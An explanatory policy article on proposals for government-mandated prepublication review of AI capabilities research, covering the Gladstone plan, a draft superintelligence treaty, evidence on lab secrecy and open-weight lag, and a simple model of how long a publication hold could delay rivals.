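# Government-mandated prepublication review of AI capabilities research

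## What prepublication review of AI research would be, and who proposes it

In prepublication review, an authority examines a paper, dataset or piece of code and can delay, change or forbid its publication. Governments have used versions of it for nuclear weapons data and cryptography. A handful of proposals, most of them made since 2024, would extend it to AI capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train and run, as distinct from research on making them safe. Authors would have to submit such work to a government or international body before publishing it.

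Suppose a university group finds a way to train a language model to the usual standard with a third less computing power. Today the group would write a paper, then post it as a preprint and put the code in a public repository, perhaps on the same day. A preprint is a paper posted publicly, usually on the server arXiv, before or without review by a journal or conference. Under mandatory review, the group would have to send the paper and code to an agency first and wait for a decision, and posting without clearance would be an offence. The agency might clear both within days, ask the group to cut the part that lets a reader reproduce the method, order a delay, called a hold, or forbid publication.

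The duty would have to apply to preprints, because in AI the preprint is often the version people use. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence organisations cite in comments on proposed AI rules, counted 4,451 citations to research articles. Of these, 1,867 (41.9%) were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. A review that began only when a journal received the manuscript would miss this early circulation.

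The group's discovery is an example of algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that yields better AI from the same computing power and data. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are best placed to use it. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan written for the US State Department, names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. But a lab in a rival country can read the same preprint, and so can someone who intends harm and has rented a few chips.

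### Neighbouring measures

Prepublication review differs from government testing of AI models, although the two often appear in the same policy documents. Testers examine a finished system. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 already assigns federal agencies benchmarking work for this kind of testing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Someone reviewing a paper has the harder task of judging what other people's future models might be able to do because of it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes "approval regulation", which requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model, from research classification, which requires a scientist to get the government's permission before releasing a finding.

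A lab's own publication rules also differ from government-mandated review, because companies withhold training methods for commercial reasons and no public authority is involved. Their secrecy still limits what a government review could accomplish, since it would only reach work that somebody wants to publish. If the frontier labs already withhold their best methods, reviewers will mainly see papers from universities, smaller companies and whichever labs still publish. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that if leading groups neither published nor leaked, outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier.

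Prepublication review also differs from limits on doing the research at all. Under a pure prepublication rule, the university group may run its experiments, learn the result and keep using it in its own laboratory, but it can't tell anyone else. A research ban would stop the experiments. Registration of research plans before work starts falls between the two, and Scher lists it as a mechanism separate from prepublication review.

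Forms of prepublication review vary greatly in how compulsory they are. In the mildest version, authors who are worried about a result may ask an agency for advice, which they are free to ignore. A funder can make submission a condition of its grants. A group that refuses then loses its funding but breaks no law, and a company that pays for its own research is unaffected. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that domestic restrictions could begin at about this level, with the publication and funding of research, because most researchers want to stay employed and within the law. The strictest version legally requires everyone whose work falls in scope to submit it, with fines or prison for those who don't.

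No general duty of that last kind appears to be in force for AI capabilities papers. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before a US agency could run such a scheme. The precedents Scher cites in 2026 are statutes on nuclear weapons data and on secret patents, not a rule about AI papers. The restrictions that the US National Security Agency was weighing in December 2026 would apply only to AI-assisted cryptography.

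### The gap that chip controls leave

Governments can control AI chips much more easily than papers, because chips are physical objects that come from a few factories. Officials can count them, license their export and, with some effort, find out where they are. The case for reviewing papers as well is that AI progress comes from computing power, data and algorithms together, so limiting only computing power would still allow progress through better data and algorithms.

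Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until they can do so safely. It would forbid training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and monitor those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Runs below $10^{22}$ would need no approval. The paper cites an earlier estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued and the thresholds stayed the same, a model that needs $10^{24}$ operations today would need only $10^{22}$ after about 4.2 years (since $3^{4.2} \approx 100$), and anyone could then train it without approval. The authorities could lower the thresholds, but then they would have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips and eventually,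 Scher and colleagues fear, ordinary consumer computers.

Some advances are also much larger than the average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. If a few results account for this much of the total progress, holding back the right paper could matter a lot, provided someone at the agency recognises its importance.

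Chip monitoring is also a poor way to detect the research as it happens. Scher reports his colleague Peter Barnett's finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, for around half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. But he adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so advancing the frontier still takes substantial computing power, which is easier to detect.

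A cap on computing power may even widen the gap, because it rewards research that makes the cap less effective. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) pointed out that once the law limits how much computation developers may use, getting more out of each operation becomes a priority for AI researchers.

All this is a good argument that methods matter but a weaker one for reviewing papers, because publication is only one way methods spread. Researchers also change employers and talk to their friends, and other groups find the same methods on their own. How useful it is to hold back a paper depends largely on the rediscovery time, which is how long other groups take to do this.

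### Slowing the frontier, or keeping others from catching up

People who favour publication controls have one of two aims, and they don't always say which. Some want the most capable systems to arrive later, whoever builds them. Others want to keep advances from rivals or malicious users while research at home continues.

Review can put rivals at a disadvantage without slowing the frontier. For example, the agency could forbid the university group to publish but pass the method on to domestic frontier labs under a secrecy agreement. Rivals may be worse off, but the frontier would move just as fast as before, or possibly faster if the agency brings the method to labs that would have overlooked the preprint.

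Something close to this happened in 1940. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, with Leo Szilard prominent among them, voluntarily withheld papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. The most important result withheld was probably a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never obtained enough. Withholding the papers seems to have kept useful knowledge from Germany, with help from the German mistake. It did not slow the most advanced work, because the American programme had the carbon measurement and used graphite in its reactors.

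Support for slowing AI development can also go with support for openness. A group of forecasters called in July 2026 for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, wants AI companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Openness is part of how the slowdown would work, because outsiders have to be able to check what the companies are doing, and a secrecy rule for research would make that harder.

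A hold on publication may also affect rivals and malicious users differently. A state with its own frontier labs can probably rediscover a withheld method before long, but a small criminal group probably can't, so a hold that delays the state by a few months might delay the criminals much longer. But a method that only helps in very large training runs is of little use to criminals anyway.

### From a suggestion to a treaty

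Prepublication review entered AI policy as a way to deal with malicious users. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 authors that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, proposed rethinking the norms of openness in AI, beginning with "pre-publication risk assessment in technical areas of special concern". The report offered this as an idea to explore and proposed no agency or penalty to enforce it. It also left competitive races between developers outside its scope, so the proposal was not meant to slow frontier AI development. Two of the authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

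Six years later, *Defense in Depth* proposed publication controls as part of a plan centred on a new agency with the power to license AI development. The State Department had commissioned the plan from Gladstone AI, a four-person company, under a $250,000 contract. Harris and colleagues delivered it in February 2024, with a notice on the first page that the views were theirs and not the government's. The executive summary doesn't mention publication controls. They appear in section 4.1.4 of the full 247-page plan. Mowshowitz describes that section as covering "publication controls on AI capabilities research" and the worry that much of this research happens outside the major labs. A licensing scheme aimed at frontier labs would not have covered any of the plan's examples, which are DPO, a simpler way of training models on human preferences; AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work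 through a task in a loop; and FlashAttention, which speeds up a core computation inside transformers.

Gladstone recommended this only tentatively, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024). The new agency it proposed could explore blocking the publication of research that improves algorithmic efficiency, in case better algorithms one day made chip controls impractical. Gladstone conceded that this might harm the US AI industry and might prove unfeasible. It was much firmer about model weights, and wanted the authorities to consider urgently whether to outlaw their publication, possibly with jail time for violations. A ban on releasing weights would still leave a university group free to post a paper on more efficient algorithms.

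The draft treaty of 2025 goes much further. Article VIII defines a class of restricted research, roughly any work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. An international office, the Research Controls division, sorts this research into "controlled" and "prohibited". The second category is called "banned" in Scher's 2026 paper and in the version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. Each government must monitor controlled research on its territory and make it available to the division for review. Nobody may carry out prohibited research, and governments must prevent it. Parties to the treaty also may not assist or share prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Article IX requires each government to set up or empower a domestic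 agency that can impose penalties.

The consequences for the university group would depend on how its training method was classified. If the method counted as banned research, the group would have been in breach when it ran the experiments, long before anyone wrote a paper, and the ban on publishing would be a backup. If the group had found the method by accident while working on something permitted, Article IX provides a secure channel to report and contain the discovery. If the method counted as controlled, the government would have to monitor the work and let the division see it. Article VIII creates a category of unpublishable results and a body to rule on them, but it does not require authors to submit a manuscript before posting it, and it leaves open how results would reach that body.

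Scher's June 2026 paper on how governments could verify compliance with restrictions on AI research supplies the missing step. It lists "pre-publication review of controlled research" as one of 28 mechanisms. High-risk organisations and researchers would submit their results to the verification authorities before publication. The authorities would check that the work was not banned, possibly using automated classifiers to save time. "High-risk" covers both those whose legitimate work is close to restricted research and those with the expertise and resources to do restricted research, so a university group with a new training method might well qualify. Scher recognises that computer scientists would have to change their habits, since they often develop code in public repositories.

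Scher describes prepublication review in one paragraph and ranks it eighth in priority among twelve mechanisms for monitoring declared organisations. For those organisations, his conclusion favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do. For secret projects, it favours whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The low rank makes sense given his purpose, because someone secretly breaking a research ban would not submit the results for review. The mechanism would mostly catch honest people who had misjudged what the ban covers. Scher also warns that, without adequate safeguards, mechanisms of this kind could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

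Mark and Scher model their classification scheme on the US Atomic Energy Act. Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including research done outside government, and anyone who published classified work would face consequences like those for publishing other classified information. Researchers could release their findings once the government had declassified them. Under ordinary review, by contrast, a paper is publishable unless an official objects. Mark and Scher's stated aims are mostly to keep knowledge from others. They want to stop methods from spreading to malicious actors, and they expect the policy to strengthen US competitiveness against rivals. They write that their paper "does not specifically endorse prioritizing" the scheme or its companion, model licensing, though elsewhere they call both policies sound and write that the government should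 use them together.

Aaron Scher contributed to all three of these papers. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where the team behind the draft treaty regards a halt as the only acceptable response to the risk of superintelligence. The explicit proposals of 2025 and 2026 are therefore better evidence of one small group's thinking than of a movement. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

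### Who leaves it out, and who objects

Other people who worry about the pace of AI have not taken up the idea. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded with 23 recommendations. None is prepublication review, and the first is that companies publicly share more information about how far they have automated their own research. IFP also wanted to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

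Federal policy has also leaned towards openness. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted at length in Interconnects' *The White House’s plan for open models*, encourages open-source and open-weight AI, partly because academic researchers depend on it. In submissions to the government that March, Ai2 (2025), the Allen Institute for AI, credited machine learning's successes to a history of open collaboration and urged the sharing of models, data and code, while Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP’s Request for Information* (2025) asked policymakers to promote open scientific innovation. Both submissions made a general case for openness and were not responding to prepublication review.

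Few people have criticized the proposals directly, probably because none has come close to becoming law. Mowshowitz, who shares most of Gladstone's worries about catastrophic risk, writes only a couple of sentences about the publication controls. He can see why Gladstone wants them but thinks that "pushing this hard this far does not seem great". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, raised a more specific problem in comments to TIME. He asked whether the proposed ban on publishing weights would simply lead the open-source community to move to Europe, where US law has limited reach. The problem is at least as serious for papers, since a researcher who wants to publish from abroad needs only a laptop and a co-author there, and people in California can read the preprint the same afternoon. Scher and colleagues would address this by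 binding as many countries as possible by treaty, but a government acting alone has no comparable solution.

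## Estimating how much a review could slow AI progress

How much a review would delay AI progress depends mostly on what share of advances researchers would otherwise publish, and on how long others would take to rediscover the ones that reviewers hold back. There is decent evidence that labs disclose less about their methods than they used to, but it is much harder to say whether they withhold most of what matters.

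### What the labs still publish

The best-known change is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI wait six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their language models on it.

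Other companies have also become less forthcoming. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The companies were most secretive about training data, training computation, and how people use the models.

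The scores of 58 and 40 are not directly comparable, because the team revised the indicators for the first time in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out. One clearer example of declining transparency is AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. But the index is only a rough guide to secrecy about algorithms, because a company can hide its data and still publish its algorithms. DeepSeek has described its training methods at length, yet it belongs to a middle group that averages 36 points.

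Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a similar trend. Industry now makes over 90% of notable models, and developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model). Frontier labs have stopped reporting parameter counts, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*.

By paper counts, however, companies as a whole show no sign of retreating from publication. In arXiv's AI section, papers written entirely by company researchers rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025, while purely academic papers rose from 5,241 to 18,335, according to The Prompt Index's *The ChatGPT Effect on AI Research Networks*. Industry-only papers made up 5.8% of the total in both years, though the affiliation is unknown for more than a third of the 2025 papers. Poleg found in the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex that Alphabet (Google's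 parent) and Microsoft publish the most AI research of any companies, and that several Chinese firms are catching up quickly. Poleg also warns that such counts do not measure quality.

Many younger companies hardly publish at all. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, searched for papers from all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at over $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), in China Science Daily, reports that more than half had never led a paper or preprint. Together, the companies had led 2,077. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations, but only 8 of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. Ioannidis did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many companies describe new models. His sample also leaves out Google DeepMind and Meta, since neither is a private start-up.

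The labs publish many papers but disclose less about how they build their best models. A single withheld paper on a better training method may matter more than a thousand published papers on applications.

### Why nobody can measure the unpublished share

Calculating what share of advances goes unpublished would require a list of all advances, including the secret ones. Only the labs could compile it, and they have commercial reasons not to. Even when they invited outside evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

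*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation. Yet labs have announced many times that their own AI tools found efficiencies for internal use, and METR finds it puzzling that the tools have not sped up overall progress. We can't determine from the public record whether the gains are real but stay inside the labs, or are smaller than the announcements suggest.

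The nearest thing to a measurement is indirect. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the benchmark scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted the equation

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log(c_i) + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is the score of model $i$, in log-odds, on a general knowledge and reasoning test, $c_i$ is the computation used to train it, and $\delta_t$ represents progress that all developers share in period $t$. The "secret sauce", $\nu_j$, is whatever developer $j$ consistently achieves beyond this shared progress. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to the model.

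Company effects explained 14–18% of the differences in performance. At the frontier, 80–90% of performance came from training computation. Shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computing power over the period, much smaller than the almost 5,000-fold growth in the computation used to train the top models.

The 14–18% does not measure the unpublished share. A company effect can come from better data or better engineers as well as from a secret algorithm. A secret that leaked within months would add little to the company effect, because rivals' models would soon improve too and the gain would appear in the equation as shared progress. Shared progress also includes methods that rivals worked out for themselves or learned from new colleagues, without a paper.

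The dominance of computing power somewhat limits what a review could achieve, since even a perfect one would leave the labs free to train larger models. But this limit is weaker than it appears, because some algorithms help more when a developer has more computation, and an equation like this one attributes part of their benefit to the computation.

### What the lag of open-weight models reveals

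Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, might offer a better test. Their developers mostly don't know the frontier labs' unpublished methods. If those methods were important and had been kept secret, open models should be far behind the frontier labs' models.

Open-weight models are between three and ten months behind the most advanced models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags from its later tests of particular skills: about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photos (September 2026) and six to seven months for cyber capabilities (October 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the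 frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks and gives a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One would expect this difference if some open models owe part of their scores to practice on the public tests.

The figure also depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI reports that the four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its combined index of benchmarks, and that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take nearly seven months. These figures all compare released models, but labs have stronger ones in-house, some of which their own employees fear are too unsafe to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The lag behind the best internal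 models must therefore be longer than the published lags.

None of this evidence shows how much of the labs' research goes unpublished. Open developers could lag by several months even if the labs published everything, because they have less computing power and need time to train their models. The lag could also be that short if the labs published nothing, since open developers might keep up by copying the labs, hiring their researchers and working out ideas themselves.

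Frontier labs already try to keep their most valuable methods secret, with strong financial reasons to succeed, yet followers still match their performance within about a year. A government hold on a paper will probably not delay followers much longer than that. The comparison is imperfect because followers can learn from a released model's answers, while a withheld university method may not be in any product. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how cheaper systems catch up with the frontier, argues that catching up could slow substantially if companies kept their innovations from spreading, but that followers still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

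### How much computing power a new method takes

Rediscovery is quick if many groups have enough compute to run the experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute those experiments take. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from text, using the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are open-weight models whose developers described their training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the operations used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it and worked out the capacity of the hardware.

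The estimate that Scher cites, that 8 H100 chips were enough for about half of the innovations, comes from these figures. About half also needed no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The original transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight much older chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these nine needed a lot of hardware to test. Excluding these nine, the number of operations per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. If hardware needs keep growing as well, the median innovation in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s.

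Barnett acknowledges that his method leaves out failed experiments and the later work of proving an idea at scale. For estimating the effect of a review, a more important gap is that it leaves out the closed labs' secret work, since he could list only public innovations. The 36 he lists are good evidence that many *published* methods took little compute to find, but the study can't show how many others stayed secret or how much compute those took.

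Barnett's list shows whose papers a review would have caught. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations and universities 7. Of the total, 24 came wholly or partly from the United States and 6 from China, though he thinks the Chinese share is probably overstated because DeepSeek tends to cite its own work. An American review that covered every paper from the United States would still have missed the other 12 innovations, a third of the list.

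The innovations were also very unequal in value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It defines the gain from a new algorithm as a function $f(C)$, where the new algorithm needs $C/f(C)$ training operations to match the performance of the old one trained with $C$. All developers benefit equally if $f$ is constant, but the largest benefit most if it grows with $C$.

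Gundlach and colleagues first removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured the loss. Most of the components improved computing efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than ten. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule for dividing computation between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7. The two advances account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

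The 88% figure rests on a long extrapolation, since the largest models tested had under 30 million parameters. The dependence on scale seems solid, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts it as conclusively shown. This dependence makes any single figure for the transformer, such as the factor of 7.2 cited in the draft treaty, hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

The most valuable advances mainly help the groups with the most chips, which are also best able to rediscover a method. This is a problem for a review meant to stop malicious users.

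### How an advance gets out

A review directly controls only papers and code, but it might partly control open-weight releases. Developers release model weights with the code that runs them, which reveals the network's design, and often with a technical report on the training. An agency could block the report, but if the law covers only papers, datasets and code, the developer could still release the weights, and other researchers could study the design.

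The remaining routes bypass the agency. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists gossip among researchers, moves from one lab to another, and reconstruction from public information. Companies try to close some of these routes themselves. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) summarises reports that DeepMind has made some departing employees stay out of the industry for up to a year. A publication rule wouldn't stop a researcher from explaining a method to new colleagues unless it also required the method to be kept secret.

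Rivals can also train on a frontier model's answers, which is usually called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this can reduce the computing power a follower needs several-fold, probably a larger saving than most papers would provide. Distillation requires access to the model but no knowledge of how the developer trained it. Review also doesn't prevent theft, and may even create a new opportunity for it, because an agency that collects every paper too important to publish would be an excellent target for foreign spies.

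Finally, someone else may have the same idea, though there are few good measurements of how long this takes. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several labs followed within months. Epoch AI gives both examples and suggests that a breakthrough speeds up imitation by showing that the result is possible. If so, a method that nobody outside its lab has heard of would take longer to rediscover than these cases suggest. Many people were also trying to copy these famous results, so an obscure trick might take longer.

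### A simple model of the delay

Suppose the rediscovery time of a withheld method is exponentially distributed with a mean of $m$ months. This means that in any given month, outsiders who haven't found the method yet have the same chance of finding it. The agency imposes a hold of $d$ months. Outsiders get the method when they rediscover it or when the hold ends, whichever comes first, so the average delay is

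$$\int_0^d e^{-t/m}\,dt = m\left(1 - e^{-d/m}\right)$$

With $m = 6$ and a hold of $d = 12$ months, the delay is 5.2 months. Doubling the hold to two years raises the delay only to 5.9 months, and even a permanent ban can't raise it above 6, because after two years nearly everyone who was going to need the paper will have managed without it.

That delay applies only to papers the agency holds, and most advances are never held. If developers publish 30% of advances, 50% of those fall under the reviewing country's authority, and the agency catches 70% of those, then the hold applies to $0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 10.5\%$ of all advances. The average delay over all advances is then about 0.54 months, or a little over two weeks.

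All these inputs are illustrative. The 30% in particular is a guess, for the reasons above. How many important papers an agency would catch depends on its screening. The table shows which inputs matter by varying them.

| What changes from the base case | Delay per withheld advance (months) | Average over all advances (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base case) | 5.2 | 0.54 |
| Developers publish 80% of advances | 5.2 | 1.5 |
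| Mean rediscovery time is 3 months | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| Mean rediscovery time is 12 months | 7.6 | 0.80 |
| Hold lasts 24 months | 5.9 | 0.62 |
| A treaty extends authority to 90% of published advances | 5.2 | 0.98 |
| 80% published, 90% under authority, 90% caught, 12-month rediscovery, 24-month hold | 10.4 | 6.7 |

A review would slow AI progress by as much as half a year only if nearly every assumption is favourable. The delay depends much more on the share of research that is published and the reach of the law than on how long the agency holds each paper, which is the only input it fully controls.

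In the base case, a developer falls 0.54 months behind on algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as estimated earlier, that developer needs about 5% more computation. The computing power behind notable models has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index, so a developer on that trend makes up the 5% in about two weeks.

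The delay also applies only to outsiders, whatever the inputs, because the lab that made the discovery keeps using its method while the paper waits. If that lab is already in the lead, holding the paper slows frontier progress only to the extent that the lab would have learned from what others built on it.

A company embargo further reduces the delay that review adds. If DeepMind withholds a paper for six months before submitting it, then with $m = 6$ outsiders have already found the method in 63% of cases. The government's twelve-month hold then adds an average of only 1.9 months.

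The model may understate the effect because it treats advances as separate, when in fact they build on each other. Suppose each generation of methods takes twelve months and can't start until outsiders have the previous one. An extra 0.54 months per generation would then slow outsiders' progress by about 4%, and the total delay would grow by about two weeks with each generation.

### What supporters can reply

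Holding academic papers for review would slow the frontier labs, because academics publish nearly everything and the labs are outsiders to academic research. Epoch AI notes that the big labs still follow the academic literature, and Barnett's seven academic innovations include FlashAttention, one of the examples in Gladstone's plan. If universities produce 7 in 36 of all advances and publish all of them, and the other inputs stay as in the base case, the labs would get the average advance about 0.35 months, or eleven days, later. This is probably an overestimate, because Barnett could not count the labs' secret methods and because labs with large clusters should rediscover advances faster than other outsiders. The delay would also fall on the researchers with the fewest resources.

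Gundlach and colleagues' results support the reply that a few papers matter far more than the average one. Two advances account for most of the gains they could explain, and Google published both. An agency that had held back only those two would have slowed progress more than one that held back hundreds of small improvements.

But weighting papers by importance doesn't by itself raise the average delay. If important papers are as likely as the rest to be published, to fall under the agency's authority and to get caught, the expected delay is the same, only much less predictable. Weighting does raise the average if the agency is better at catching important papers, or if their findings take longer to rediscover. A really new idea could plausibly take longer to rediscover, though there's little evidence either way. It's doubtful that the agency would be better at catching papers whose benefit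 depends on scale. A reviewer in 2017 would have seen a transformer trained on eight chips, a scale at which its advantage was a fraction of what it later became. The Chinchilla rule makes almost no difference in small models. And the DeepMind researcher's remark about the transformer suggests that companies are now least likely to publish the papers a reviewer would most want to see.

A better argument from supporters of a halt is that all these estimates assume today's conditions. Scher considers research restrictions as one part of an agreement that also stops large-scale training. Under such an agreement, developers could no longer make up for a missing algorithm by using more chips, and far fewer people would be looking for it. Scher informally guesses that the effort going into frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once the research is illegal. If rediscovery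 slows in proportion, a mean of 6 months becomes at least 60. With a mean of 60 months, a twelve-month hold on a paper delays outsiders by 10.9 months, and a permanent ban delays them by five years on average. A review that hardly matters today could therefore matter a great deal under the agreement, although part of the delay would come from the ban on doing the research.

A halt would also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that algorithms may have favoured large-scale training because developers were expanding their computing power. Barnett similarly expects researchers short of chips to turn to methods that need fewer of them. Small groups can find such methods without anyone noticing, and the methods would let someone build a dangerous model on hardware the treaty doesn't monitor.

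The assumption that fewer researchers means slower rediscovery may not last either. IFP reports that Anthropic's models now significantly outperform humans on a task of speeding up AI training when both have the same limited time. If outsiders can run thousands of such models on a problem, rediscovery might take weeks. If it takes a month on average, a hold can delay outsiders by at most a month on average, however long it lasts.

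## Defining which AI research must be submitted

In the simple model of delay, the agency is assumed to catch 70% of the important papers within its authority. It can only catch papers that its rules cover, and a rule covering "research that could speed up AI" would be too broad, because almost any work in computer science could do that. Authors need a test they can apply to their manuscripts before posting them, especially if a wrong answer is an offence.

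### Four ways to draw the line

A rule could select papers by subject, by the size of the improvement, by who wrote them, or by how much computing power the experiments took.

A subject list is the easiest definition to apply. Barnett sorted the 36 innovations he studied into six groups: network architecture, data and tokenization (how text is split into the units a model reads), training steps that need less computation, scaling laws (how to divide computation as models grow), training across many chips, and changes to the training process. A list made of these groups would cover all 36 innovations, but probably also thousands of papers that no frontier lab will ever use. It would also miss any subject its drafters hadn't thought of. Barnett studied only pretraining, so his groups leave out the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that produces reasoning models.

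A stated cut in training computation gets closer to what the agency cares about. Suppose authors must submit any method that reaches the same performance with at least 20% less computation. A 20% cut is a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency, so in the notation of Gundlach and colleagues the rule is

$$f(C_0) \ge 1.25$$

for some reference amount of computation $C_0$. The answer depends on $C_0$ and on the old method chosen for comparison, so the rule has to fix both. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress can look exponential against one baseline and non-existent against another. Gains also overlap. When they combined the improvements they had tested separately, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. And authors who want to avoid review can divide their work. Three papers that each improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 all stay below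 the line, though together they might reach 1.33.

Scher's version of review applies to high-risk organisations and researchers, so whether a paper is covered depends on who wrote it. The agency can then tell that a paper is covered without assessing its content, and it has a manageable number of people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, compared with about 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences. But this rule covers a frontier lab's paper on medical scans and misses a breakthrough by an unknown graduate student. If it covered only companies, it would have missed the university innovations on Barnett's list.

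A mandate could cover research that uses more than a set amount of computing power, a criterion familiar from the regulation of AI models. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) called compute thresholds the most popular way to define the scope of frontier AI rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that they are appealing because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the rules burden almost nobody else.

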